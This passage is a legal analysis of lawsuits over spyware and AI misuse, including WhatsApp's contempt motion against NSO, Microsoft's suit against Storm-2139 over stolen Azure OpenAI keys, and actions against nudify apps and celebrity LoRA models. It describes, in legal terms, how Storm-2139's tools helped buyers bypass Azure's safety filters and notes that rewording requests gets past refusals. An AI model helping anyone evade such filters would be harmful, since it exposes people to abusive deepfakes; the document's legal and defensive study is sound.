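Apple's doubts about NSO's evidence came partly from an article in *The Guardian* on 25 July 2024, which reported that Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO in July 2020 to keep them out of WhatsApp's case. The Record adds that the Israeli government reportedly edited NSO's court filings and issued a gag order to stop the Israeli press from covering the seizure. *The Guardian* had worked on the story with Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists. *Apple Files to Drop Lawsuit against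 NSO Following Revelations by Forbidden Stories* (Abreu, 2024) describes Apple's motion as a result of that reporting, though Apple took no position on whether the story was true.

If that was true, NSO may have been unable to hand over some documents. But Hamilton had already ruled that Israeli law was no excuse. WhatsApp's lawyer Greg Andres told her that NSO's conduct was "willful", according to Courthouse News.

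Apple's motion described what NSO "and others" had done to avoid producing information, but that passage is redacted in the public version. Donato allowed the redaction out of comity, a court's respect for the courts of other countries.

The article also worried Apple because the journalists had reportedly obtained their material through a hack of Israel's justice ministry, which meant that even closely guarded papers connected with a lawsuit could leak.

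NSO agreed that the case should end, but it wanted Donato to bar Apple from bringing the same claims again, or else make Apple pay some of NSO's legal costs. NSO Group's *Defendants' Statement in Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Voluntary Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2024) argued that everyone who sues in an American court must disclose evidence and that Apple knew this in 2021. It denied that NSO or its lawyers had ever leaked an opponent's confidential material, and pointed out that the documents in the *Guardian* story were NSO's own, not WhatsApp's.

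NSO was right that the story did not show anyone breaking an American court's confidentiality order. But Apple feared theft as well as misconduct, and a law firm can follow such an order and still be hacked. The Daily Herald reported that Apple was worried about NSO's lawyers being hacked. It also reported that Google had recently found Russia using some of NSO's hacking tools, which experts thought Russia had probably stolen from an authorized customer.

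On 12 November 2024, Donato let Apple withdraw its suit against NSO (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Voluntary Dismissal and Sealing*, 2024). He left Apple free to sue again and refused to award NSO its costs, which he thought were probably modest because so little had happened in the case. In practice, a new CFAA claim would have to concern newer attacks, because plaintiffs have only two years to sue after an attack or its discovery.

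### The 2026 contempt motion

WhatsApp's injunction against NSO became enforceable on 28 January 2026. On 8 June, WhatsApp and Meta told Hamilton that NSO had started violating it "almost immediately", according to The Wire's *Meta Says NSO Continued Pegasus Operations Despite WhatsApp Injunction* (2026). They accused NSO of opening WhatsApp accounts to test its spyware and of using WhatsApp in February and April to send people links that would infect their phones.

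The evidence came from one witness, Andrew Blaich, a security engineer on Meta's threat intelligence team. He had found 23 accounts and 34 groups that he linked to NSO, all new since the injunction took effect. More than 20 of the groups appeared to be for testing. They covered at least 13 countries and often had names like "Tests in Guinea 25.02.2026", a pattern Meta had previously seen in NSO's testing. A WhatsApp user had also reported a photograph, sent by one of the accounts, of a desk mat with NSO's logo.

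WhatsApp learned of the malicious links from users' reports too. Meta said an NSO customer had sent the February links through infrastructure that NSO operated. Blaich attributed both campaigns to NSO "with high confidence", citing the web domains, their technical behaviour and similarities to earlier Pegasus operations. The injunction does not bind NSO's customers, so Meta argued that NSO broke it by supplying the infrastructure, "whoever sends the message".

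The companies asked for daily fines that would rise until NSO complied. They also wanted a list of every WhatsApp account and internet address NSO was using to reach the service, and sworn statements of compliance from NSO's chief executive and executive chairman. Hamilton had left such statements out of the injunction.

NSO replied that WhatsApp had not adequately tied the activity to NSO, according to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026). WhatsApp answered that NSO deliberately hides this link by sending its traffic through anonymizing systems, and "now invokes the uncertainty it creates as a defense".

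WhatsApp had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, so the judge had to find the claim highly probable. The only higher standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is required for a criminal conviction.

On 16 October 2026 Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp's evidence was insufficient. Smalley reported that she wrote that the companies "took a calculated risk" by limiting its detail. Blaich had said that the accounts showed "technical and behavioral signatures" of earlier NSO testing, including how they were registered and their connections to infrastructure that NSO was known to control. But WhatsApp would not explain exactly how he had found them, because it feared that doing so would make spyware companies harder to catch.

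Without those details, it is hard to judge how often the same signatures appear on accounts unrelated to NSO, or how Meta knew who controlled the infrastructure. The clues WhatsApp was willing to show were suggestive but weak, because anyone can name a group "Tests in Guinea" or photograph a desk mat.

Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that exposing WhatsApp's methods would help NSO, foreign intelligence services and criminals. She said that requiring WhatsApp to expose them would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". "Complete" is too strong, since the injunction remains in force and WhatsApp can bring a new motion with better evidence. But the ruling benefits vendors that hide well, and each new attempt to prove a violation may help them learn how they are detected.

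Even so, Hamilton's decision seems right on the evidence WhatsApp gave her. If a judge could fine a company just because a platform's engineer was confident, a platform could also win against someone it had misidentified. It would be better to look for a solution in how courts handle sensitive evidence.

### Sealing, restricted access and neutral experts

Courts can seal a filing to keep it from the public. Sealing would have protected Blaich's methods from other spyware vendors and from criminals, but NSO would still have seen them. A defendant is normally entitled to see the evidence against it, so a judge can rarely decide a civil case on material that only one side has read.

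A judge can also restrict evidence to "attorneys' eyes only". The other side's outside lawyers, and usually court-approved experts, may read it, but their client may not. This fits WhatsApp's problem better, since it most wanted to keep the evidence from NSO's engineers. But the restriction does not remove Apple's worry about hacked lawyers. It also makes a defence harder, because the lawyers cannot ask their client's engineers whether a particular signature is theirs.

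Evidence is useless if access to it is too restricted, as with the source code that NSO would show only in Israel. Hamilton held the resulting gap in the evidence against NSO. In 2026, WhatsApp was the party that withheld evidence, and because it also had the burden of proof, it lost the motion.

The federal rules of evidence also let a judge appoint a neutral expert, who could examine Meta's raw data and report whether it points to NSO. Far fewer people would see the methods. NSO could still question the expert, and the expert would have to give reasons, so some of the methods would probably become known. Smalley's account of the ruling mentions no such appointment. Appointing an expert looks like the most promising option for a dispute that depends on a few technical questions.

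A platform can also use evidence that reveals nothing about its detection systems, such as users' reports of malicious links or an independent laboratory's examination of an infected phone. It could instead disclose a detection method that it no longer uses, but it would have to wait until the method was out of date to enforce the injunction.

### NSO's appeal

NSO appealed to the Ninth Circuit and in November 2025 asked Hamilton to suspend the injunction during the appeal. It called the likely damage "catastrophic" (Smalley, 2025, *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case, saying it is 'catastrophic'*). CyberScoop reported NSO's more specific argument that the order required it to destroy code and that no later payment could make up for the loss.

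In December, Hamilton refused to stay the injunction. She found that NSO had not made a strong case that it would win on liability, because the undisputed evidence showed it had gone "far beyond" its authorized use of WhatsApp, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025).

Eleven civil society groups, led by Access Now and including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Reporters Without Borders, filed a brief supporting the injunction on 20 May 2026 (Access Now, 2026). They argued that journalists and activists depend on encrypted messages and that NSO would go on enabling abuses without the injunction. In response to NSO's claim that encryption hinders the police, they said that encryption also protects the US government, that American agencies can gather intelligence lawfully without breaking it, and that NSO itself threatens national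 security. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argued in its own brief that American courts can hold spyware companies liable under existing hacking laws.

NSO filed a reply on 17 August 2026. By then the dispute also covered an award of legal fees to WhatsApp. NSO argued that the award should be vacated if the appeals court reversed the contract claim, the injunction or the punitive damages, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

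The effect of a reversal would depend on which part of the judgment fell:

- **The California hacking claim:** WhatsApp would lose the $4 million in punitive damages, which rest on that statute. It could probably keep the $444,719 in compensation, because it also won on the federal claim and the contract claim.
- **The federal hacking claim:** The money would probably survive, but other platforms would lose the case's most useful precedent.
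- **The injunction:** NSO could return to WhatsApp without risking contempt, although WhatsApp could still block its accounts. NSO would not get back any code it had already destroyed.

None of these outcomes would revive NSO's immunity defence, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2021. Hamilton's rulings do not bind other judges, but a published Ninth Circuit decision for WhatsApp would bind federal trial courts throughout the western states, where Meta, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters.

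### Misuse detection at AI companies

A company that runs a hosted model looks for abuse much as WhatsApp does. It can compare how people register and pay for accounts, which devices they share and what they ask the model to do. If abusers learned which patterns lead to a ban, they could reword their requests or spread them over more accounts. Apple's argument that any disclosure puts detection at risk therefore applies to AI companies too.

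Providers of hosted AI models have one advantage over WhatsApp, whose encryption stops it from reading its users' messages. They can usually keep records of requests and the model's answers, so they can show a court the abusive images or text without explaining how they found them. Proving who was behind an account is harder and may require the same kind of sensitive evidence that WhatsApp withheld. Microsoft had to prove this when it sued over stolen keys to its AI service.

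The dilemma is worst when the defendant has money and good lawyers. If the defendant never responds, the company can win a default judgment without handing over anything in discovery. But people who ignore a lawsuit are also likely to ignore an injunction, and the company would still need clear and convincing evidence to have them held in contempt.

An AI company that wins an injunction against an established business should therefore ask at the outset for sworn compliance reports, a list of the defendant's accounts and a neutral monitor. Courts may refuse, as Hamilton's order shows, but with these measures the company would not have to rely only on its own detection. These measures would do little for the publisher of an open-weight model, which normally has no record of how people use their copies.

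## Lawsuits over the abuse of hosted AI models

Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 is the closest AI counterpart to WhatsApp's case against NSO, which had offices, executives and lawyers. The defendants in Microsoft's case were much harder to find. When Microsoft filed its complaint on 19 December 2024, it could not yet name the ten people it was suing.

The case went to Judge Michael Nachmanoff in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case then became *Microsoft v. Yadegarnia*, after the first defendant.

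### What Microsoft alleged

Customers of the Azure OpenAI Service run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. Their software connects with an API key, a string of characters that Azure uses to grant access and bill the customer. Members of the group Storm-2139 found customers' credentials exposed on public websites, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. The group's software used the stolen keys to send buyers' requests to Azure and helped the buyers get around the safety filters.

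In its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), Microsoft says the activity ran from at least July 2024 until September, when it cancelled the stolen credentials. It also says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The celebrities are not parties to the case, and any damages would go to Microsoft.

Three of the defendants, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft sued them because most of its claims concern the unauthorized access, not the images.

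### The seven counts

| Count | Act alleged | What Microsoft must prove | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Entering Azure's computers with stolen keys | Intentional access without authorization that caused damage, and a loss of at least $5,000 in a year | "Damage" means harm to data or systems, and Microsoft mostly describes staff time and unpaid usage |
| Circumvention | Getting past the key check and the safety filters | The defendants bypassed a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | Courts disagree about stolen passwords, and a filter may not control access to any work |
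| Trafficking in circumvention tools | Making or supplying the software and the service | The tools existed mainly for circumvention, or the defendants marketed them for it | It depends on the same reading of copyright law |
| False designation of origin (trademark) | Distributing images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source | Commercial use of the mark that is likely to confuse people about origin or approval | Microsoft's own service added the label, and the label was accurate |
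| Racketeering | Running a joint enterprise by means of wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials | An enterprise, a pattern of at least two such crimes, and injury to business or property | The dated crimes cover less than two months |
| Trespass to chattels | Using Microsoft's computers without permission | Intentional interference that harmed the computers or reduced their value | A few thousand images are a tiny load for Azure |
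| Interference with contracts | Draining the accounts of paying customers | The defendants knew of the contracts and intentionally disrupted them, causing damage | The customers kept their side of the bargain |

The CFAA claim is the strongest. Judge Hamilton had to work out how NSO exceeded the access that every WhatsApp user has, but a person with a stolen key has no authorized access at all. Even so, Microsoft chose an awkward provision, which requires the intruder to have damaged data or a system. The provisions WhatsApp won under do not require this and seem a better fit. Microsoft also asked for punitive damages under the CFAA, which does not provide for them.

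The trademark claim is much weaker. Azure attaches a hidden label with Microsoft's name to each image, following an industry standard for recording where media files come from. Microsoft argues that people who find the label on an abusive image may think the company approved. But few people inspect an image's hidden data, and Microsoft also alleges that the defendants' system could replace the label, which people trying to exploit Microsoft's name would have no reason to do.

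Plaintiffs bring racketeering claims because a win triples the damages and adds legal fees. In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), however, the Supreme Court held that crimes spanning only a few weeks or months form the required pattern only if they threaten to continue. The specific dates Microsoft gives run from 26 July to 17 September 2024. Microsoft also says the fraudulent messages continued until at least January 2025, but that sentence still contains a drafter's placeholder for the date. Its better argument is that the group would start again as soon as it had new keys.

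Microsoft has a helpful precedent for its trespass claim, the kind of claim that WhatsApp lost under California law. In 1998 the federal court where Microsoft sued held that bulk emailers had trespassed on America Online's computers by using up their capacity.

The defendant from Hong Kong faces only two of the seven counts, trafficking and racketeering. Microsoft accuses him of adapting the relay software to Google's cloud, apparently for use with stolen Google credentials, but does not allege that he entered Azure. The trafficking count is therefore the main legal risk for a person who builds a tool and leaves the break-ins to others. Microsoft did not apply to him the conspiracy reasoning that had worked against NSO.

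### Is a safety filter a lock on a copyrighted work?

Both circumvention counts rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed largely to protect films and music from copying. The act forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure meets this definition if, in normal operation, it requires people to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get at the work.

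Microsoft's argument has four steps:

1. Copyright protects the software that runs Azure, including the filtering software.
2. The system of API keys controls who may use that software.
3. The defendants bypassed that control by sending stolen keys in requests that imitated genuine ones.
4. They also defeated the normal operation of the filters, and so reached parts of the software that Azure would otherwise have closed to them.

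The first two steps are plausible, since software is copyrightable and a key is information that a user must supply to get in. Courts disagree about the third. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York federal judge held that using someone else's valid password does not bypass the lock, because the lock worked as designed. A California federal judge rejected that reasoning in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). Neither decision binds the court in Virginia.

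Only the fourth step is new, and it is hard to accept. Azure's filters run a user's request and the resulting image through models that detect hate, sex, violence and self-harm, and return an error if they find too much. Even a blocked request uses the filtering software, and a user whose request succeeds receives a picture without ever seeing Microsoft's code. Microsoft can't rely on copyright in the picture either, because it does not claim any, and the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author.

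Microsoft's best precedent may be *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). Blizzard, the maker of the online game *World of Warcraft*, used a program that detected cheating software and cut off players who ran it. The Ninth Circuit held that this program controlled access to the game as players experienced it on Blizzard's servers, and that MDY had violated the trafficking ban by selling software to evade it. A safety filter also monitors use and blocks some of it, but Azure's customers see only the output they asked for, not a copyrighted world like the one the game's players saw and heard.

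If a court accepted the filter argument, anyone who reworded a request to get past a refusal could owe the provider at least $200, and doing so wilfully for profit could be a crime. That would include many security researchers, who test models this way. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI bias and trustworthiness, partly because it thought the researchers' real obstacle was providers' power to close accounts. A judge could avoid creating such broad liability by ruling for Microsoft on the keys alone.

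Other companies have also invoked the circumvention ban. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York, accuses three data-collection firms and the AI search company Perplexity of circumventing protections to take Reddit content. Reddit has yet to prove its case, but the protected material in this case is at least text that people wrote and others want to read.

### Damages per act

The circumvention counts could be worth far more than the others. A plaintiff may choose a fixed sum of $200 to $2,500 for each act in place of its actual losses, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts:

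- 2,500 × $200 = $500,000
- 2,500 × $2,500 = $6,250,000

Microsoft alleges another 2,500 acts of trafficking. The two counts together could bring it $1 million to $12.5 million if the judge did not treat them as the same wrong. Even the minimum for one count is more than WhatsApp's compensation from NSO, and the sum, unlike that award, rises with the amount of abuse.

Whether Microsoft's figure holds up depends largely on what counts as an act. Thousands of images easily support it if each request to Azure is a separate act, but the number could fall to a handful if the act is the use of a particular stolen key.

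Courts sometimes award large sums on this basis. In April 2026 a New York federal court ordered Anna's Archive, an online library of pirated works, to pay $322 million to Spotify and several music publishers. Nearly $300 million was for circumvention, equal to the maximum award for about 120,000 acts of circumvention. The site's operators never appeared in court, and Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) calls payment unlikely.

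### Suing people who are abroad or anonymous

A plaintiff in a federal court can sue unidentified people as "John Does" and ask the judge for early discovery. The plaintiff can then subpoena the companies that host the defendants' websites or email and replace the Does with real names.

In the Storm-2139 case, some associates of the anonymous defendants made them easier to identify. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group speculated online about who the Does were. Some published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. The sender of one email claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. If that is roughly true, Microsoft sued only a tiny share of the people involved.

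Microsoft withheld the names of two Americans, one in Illinois and one in Florida, to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme*. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason but kept the right to sue again.

Judges often let Microsoft serve court papers on such defendants by email and on a public website. A defendant who does not answer within 21 days risks a default judgment, even if the plaintiff does not know the defendant's name. In its *Order* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia gave Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against "John Does 1-2", hackers whom Microsoft links to North Korea.

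The court must still have jurisdiction over each defendant. Microsoft points out that the group used .org and .net web addresses, whose registries are run from Reston, Virginia, and that its system copied images to an Amazon server in the state. The argument about addresses is weak, because people who choose a .org address rarely think about Virginia. Hamilton had dismissed a similar argument about a server that NSO allegedly rented in California.

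Microsoft therefore also relies on Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court hearing a federal claim count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole United States if no single state's courts have jurisdiction. The defendants used services from Microsoft, Amazon and the internet company Cloudflare, and attacked American companies. These contacts should be enough for the federal counts, and relying on them spares Microsoft a dispute like the one over NSO's 43 transmissions through California.

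Even when a court has jurisdiction, its judgment may be hard to collect abroad. Iranian courts are very unlikely to enforce a judgment from a court in Virginia. English courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the country where it was issued or took part in the case, and British law bars them from enforcing tripled damages.

### Seizing domains

A domain seizure avoids most of these difficulties because the order goes to the company that controls the web address, and that company is often American. Under Rule 65, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without telling the defendant if a warning would give the defendant time to do the harm first. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the plaintiff then asks for a preliminary injunction. Microsoft first maps as much of a group's infrastructure as it can so that it can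 seize everything at once, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*.

Before Storm-2139's members knew of the suit, Microsoft used this procedure to take over a website the group depended on. Two later cases against other criminal services show how much the method can accomplish.

RaccoonO365 sold kits for stealing passwords through fake Microsoft sign-in pages, and later added an AI-powered service for running larger campaigns. In September 2025 Microsoft won an order from a New York federal court to seize 338 RaccoonO365 domains. Police in Nigeria made arrests connected with the operation that December, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of its cases.

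Fox Tempest abused a Microsoft service that certifies software as genuine. Its operators opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts and sold the resulting certificates to criminals, who used them to disguise malware. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the operators moved to rented virtual machines in February 2026 and continued, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). In May 2026 a New York federal judge granted an injunction directing the domain registrar GoDaddy and the hosting company Cloudzy to keep the group from controlling a domain, according to Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*.

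Groups can also rebuild after a seizure. In 2023, Microsoft sued three people in Vietnam over a business that had created hundreds of millions of fake Microsoft accounts. They violated the first injunction, and Microsoft had to get a second in July 2024, according to its law firm Cahill (2024). In some cases the court appoints a monitor who can approve the seizure of new domains as they appear, so Microsoft does not have to start again. One such monitor, in a case against Chinese state hackers, served until June 2025.

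A judge who has heard only one side can also make mistakes. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a court to hand it domains belonging to No-IP, a legitimate service that gives customers a stable web address, because some customers were spreading malware. No-IP had received no warning and said the seizure affected millions of innocent users, according to Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014). An AI company that seized the address of a general-purpose relay could do similar damage, since many lawful businesses pass customers' requests to AI models.

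### What has come of these suits

No final judgment or ruling on the merits of the seven counts has become public in the Storm-2139 case. To grant a preliminary injunction, the court must have thought that Microsoft would probably win on at least one claim, but the defendants were still anonymous at that point. In its case list, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft credits the suit with cutting off the group's revenue. The list includes no damages or arrests, although Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

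Google brought its first suit over misuse of its Gemini models in June 2026, according to *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026). It sued 25 unnamed members of a China-based network it calls the Outsider Enterprise, which rented out phishing tools for as little as $88 a week. Members allegedly encouraged one another to use Gemini to write code for fake websites, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini*.

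Google based the case on racketeering and trademark law, and would have much the same claims if the defendants had written all the code themselves. The suit therefore offers little guidance on when misusing a model is itself unlawful.

Resellers still sell access to hosted AI models, including in China, where Anthropic does not offer its Claude models. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that services there resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts, and that Chinese AI labs use these services to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have sued such a reseller, and an American judgment would be hard to enforce in China.

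### The customer who pays

Storm-2139 stole its access, but abusers more commonly open accounts in their own names, pay for them and prompt the model into producing output that the terms of use forbid. Most of Microsoft's claims fail against these users.

The main obstacle to a CFAA claim is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose, and prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. The majority warned that the prosecutors' reading would make criminals of millions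 of people who break workplace rules or website terms.

The Supreme Court compared computer access to a gate that is either up or down. The gate to the model is up for a paying customer, but the provider could reply that its safety filter is a second gate, which is down for forbidden requests. It could also cite the NSO ruling, in which Hamilton found liability because NSO used ordinary access to get information that ordinary users cannot get. But NSO extracted existing facts about particular phones, whereas a picture that a model makes on request was not stored in a restricted part of the computer beforehand. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract can close a gate as a technical barrier can, so a provider could still argue that its contract does.

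The other claims do not fill the gap:

- **Circumvention:** Without a stolen key, everything depends on the weak argument that a filter controls access to a copyrighted work.
- **Racketeering:** A customer who gives a real name and pays has probably not committed fraud against the provider.
- **Trespass and interference:** The customer has bought the computing time and is not draining anyone else's account.
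- **Trademark:** The provider would need a misleading use of its name, which most abuse does not involve.

The remaining claim is breach of contract. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids working around technical limits and reselling access, and its code of conduct bans sexual content and abuse of individuals. Yet Microsoft brought no contract claim against Storm-2139, probably because the group had used other people's accounts. The agreement makes customers responsible for how others use their accounts, so Microsoft's clearest contract claims would have been against the theft victims. Microsoft did sue the Fox Tempest operators, who had opened accounts themselves, for breach.

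Providers have sued account holders for breaking their terms before. Google's *Complaint* (2022) accused a man of using dozens of fraudulent accounts to sell puppies that did not exist. LinkedIn had little success using the CFAA against hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, but a judge found in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

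Contract damages are usually modest. They compensate the provider for its own loss, which may be close to nothing if the customer paid for every request, and courts do not normally add punitive damages. A provider could fix the damages in advance in its terms, as the social network X does by claiming $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects without permission. Courts enforce such clauses only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, and it is hard to estimate how much an abusive image costs the company whose model generated it.

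Closing a customer's account can strengthen an AI provider's case under the CFAA. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures violated it by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. An AI provider can likewise ban a customer in writing and sue if the customer returns under another name, though it would face the same problem of proof that defeated WhatsApp's contempt motion.

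## Nudify apps and altered open models

Account bans do not stop someone who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and runs it elsewhere. Much of the nudify trade works this way. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a study of the technology behind fake intimate images, counts more than 200 nudify services that build on openly available models.

### Why hacking law does not help

NSO was liable because of what it did on WhatsApp's servers, but a nudify app does not need to access the servers of the companies whose users it harms. A customer copies a photograph, perhaps from a social network, and uploads it to the app's website. A model running on machines the operator owns or rents then generates the fake.

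Nobody in that sequence enters a computer without permission, because the social network showed the photograph to someone who was allowed to see it and the hosting company agreed to run the website. The network therefore has no claim under the CFAA. It also has no claim for trespass to chattels, because nothing damaged or slowed its machines. The hosting company could sue the operator for breaking its terms of use, but closing the account is quicker and costs almost nothing.

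The CFAA would matter again if an operator stole access to a hosted model, as Storm-2139 did, or kept using a platform after a written ban, as Power Ventures did. The maker of the CrushAI apps came close to the second case, since it kept placing ads on Facebook and Instagram after Meta had removed earlier ones. Meta sued in Hong Kong under its own terms of use rather than the CFAA.

### Meta's suit against the maker of CrushAI

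CrushAI's websites could turn one photograph of a person into a video of them undressing, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Meta's platforms supplied about 90 percent of the apps' traffic in early 2025. Meta removed CrushAI's ads for three web domains after a journalist reported them, but about 230 copies of the ads promoting a fourth domain stayed online, according to 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic*.

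Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the apps, in June 2025. Meta alleged that the company had run more than 87,000 ads that broke Meta's rules by February 2025, CNN's Duffy reports in *Meta sues maker of explicit deepfake app for dodging its rules*. Joy Timeline had allegedly created at least 170 business accounts to buy the ads and displayed them on more than 135 Facebook pages. One ad promised to "erase any clothes on girls". Meta argued that everyone who uses Facebook agrees to its terms, which forbid such ads.

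Because the company is based in Hong Kong, suing there meant Meta would not have to persuade a foreign court to enforce an American judgment. But the money at stake was small. Meta put its loss from investigating the ads, answering regulators and enforcing its rules at $289,000, or about $3.30 per ad, and it had also charged for the ads. The city's District Court, where Meta filed, hears civil claims only up to HK$3 million, or about $385,000.

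In *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025), Meta said it aimed to stop Joy Timeline from advertising CrushAI on its platforms. A court order against these ads would let Meta seek contempt penalties if they returned. It would not close the apps, delete the pictures made with them, stop ads on other platforms or bind other nudify companies. The people behind Joy Timeline could also register a new company, and Meta would then have to prove the connection.

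Losing the ads could still ruin an app that got nine-tenths of its visitors from Meta, but larger competitors depend on ads much less. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that works on online harm, traced 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Over half of the visits came from people who went straight to the site, a quarter from unpaid search results, 3.6 percent from social media, and 2.7 percent from display ads.

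No judgment or settlement in Meta's case has become public, and other advertisers kept running nudify ads. Meta ran more than 25,000 of them in 2025, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted another 11,336 from February 2026 onward, of which Meta eventually removed about 86 percent. Meta blamed criminals who adapt their tactics to get past its checks. That may explain some of the ads, but 5,909 of them promoted domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

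Many advertisers also buy through an intermediary. In July 2026, the OECD's *Meta Platforms Hosted Thousands of AI 'Nudify' App Ads* (2026) recorded that a Chinese firm, GatherOne, had placed most of the thousands of ads that an investigation found. Meta does business with GatherOne directly and could stop without a lawsuit. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, the watchdog that investigated GatherOne, told Indicator that Meta tolerates such resellers because they bring in billions of dollars.

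### The supply of fine-tuned models

People who do not want to pay for an app can make the images at home. This once took considerable skill because the older face-swap tools were hard to use, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan. Now they can download a version of a newer image model that someone else has fine-tuned to depict a particular person.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured this supply on Civitai, a site where people share image models. The Oxford researchers used Civitai's programming interface to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant a realistic depiction of a real person. At the end of 2024 they found 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in just over two years. Uploaders used the tag loosely, since one of the women depicted had fewer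 than 10,000 Instagram followers.

They also hand-labelled a separate set of popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds. Of the 2,083 models that depicted identifiable people, 96 percent depicted women.

Four-fifths of the models tagged "Celebrity" were made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file to steer a model and leaves the original model unchanged. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. A few people make many of the models, and one user had uploaded 975 of them.

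These figures measure the availability of tools for abuse, not how often people used them for it. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and download counts do not show what people did with the files. Fewer than 15 percent of the models carried the tag "sexy", and hardly any had more explicit tags. But uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its site, but not models that could produce them.

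### Who can enforce an open model's licence

The company that published the original model might sue if its licence forbids such uses, but some licences don't. GPT-J, the base model for both Kilcher's 4chan bots and WormGPT, was released under the Apache licence, which lets people use the software for any purpose.

The early versions of Stable Diffusion, the most widely altered family of image models, have a stricter licence called Open RAIL. It forbids using the model to break the law, harm minors or harass people. Anyone who redistributes the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. The terms are meant to bind every later recipient as firmly as the first, but American courts enforce standard terms only against people who had reasonable notice of them and showed that they agreed. Someone who got the file from a stranger in a chat group may meet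 neither condition.

The right to sue belongs mainly to whoever granted the licence. People depicted in the images are not parties to it, but they could argue that they may enforce its ban on harassment because the ban exists for their benefit. A distant precedent is a 2023 ruling by a California judge that allowed the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit group, to continue a suit claiming that buyers of Vizio televisions can enforce the open-source licence on the software inside. No victim of fake images appears to have tried this argument.

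A developer that sued would struggle to show a loss, since it gave the model away. The main exception is a model whose licence bans commercial use. Black Forest Labs released one version of its Flux model for non-commercial use only and sells licences to businesses. A nudify site that charges for pictures made with that version breaches the licence, and the developer could claim the fee it should have received. The damages would then reflect the price of a business licence rather than the harm to the people depicted.

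Copyright offers better remedies and requires no agreement between the parties. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of a free software licence can infringe copyright. But it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, because an automated training process sets them and they may not satisfy the human-author rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Another obstacle is *MDY v. Blizzard*, which may help Microsoft with its safety-filter argument. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the conduct involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Redistributing a model clearly copies it, but typing a request for an abusive picture may not, and a LoRA file need not contain the original model.

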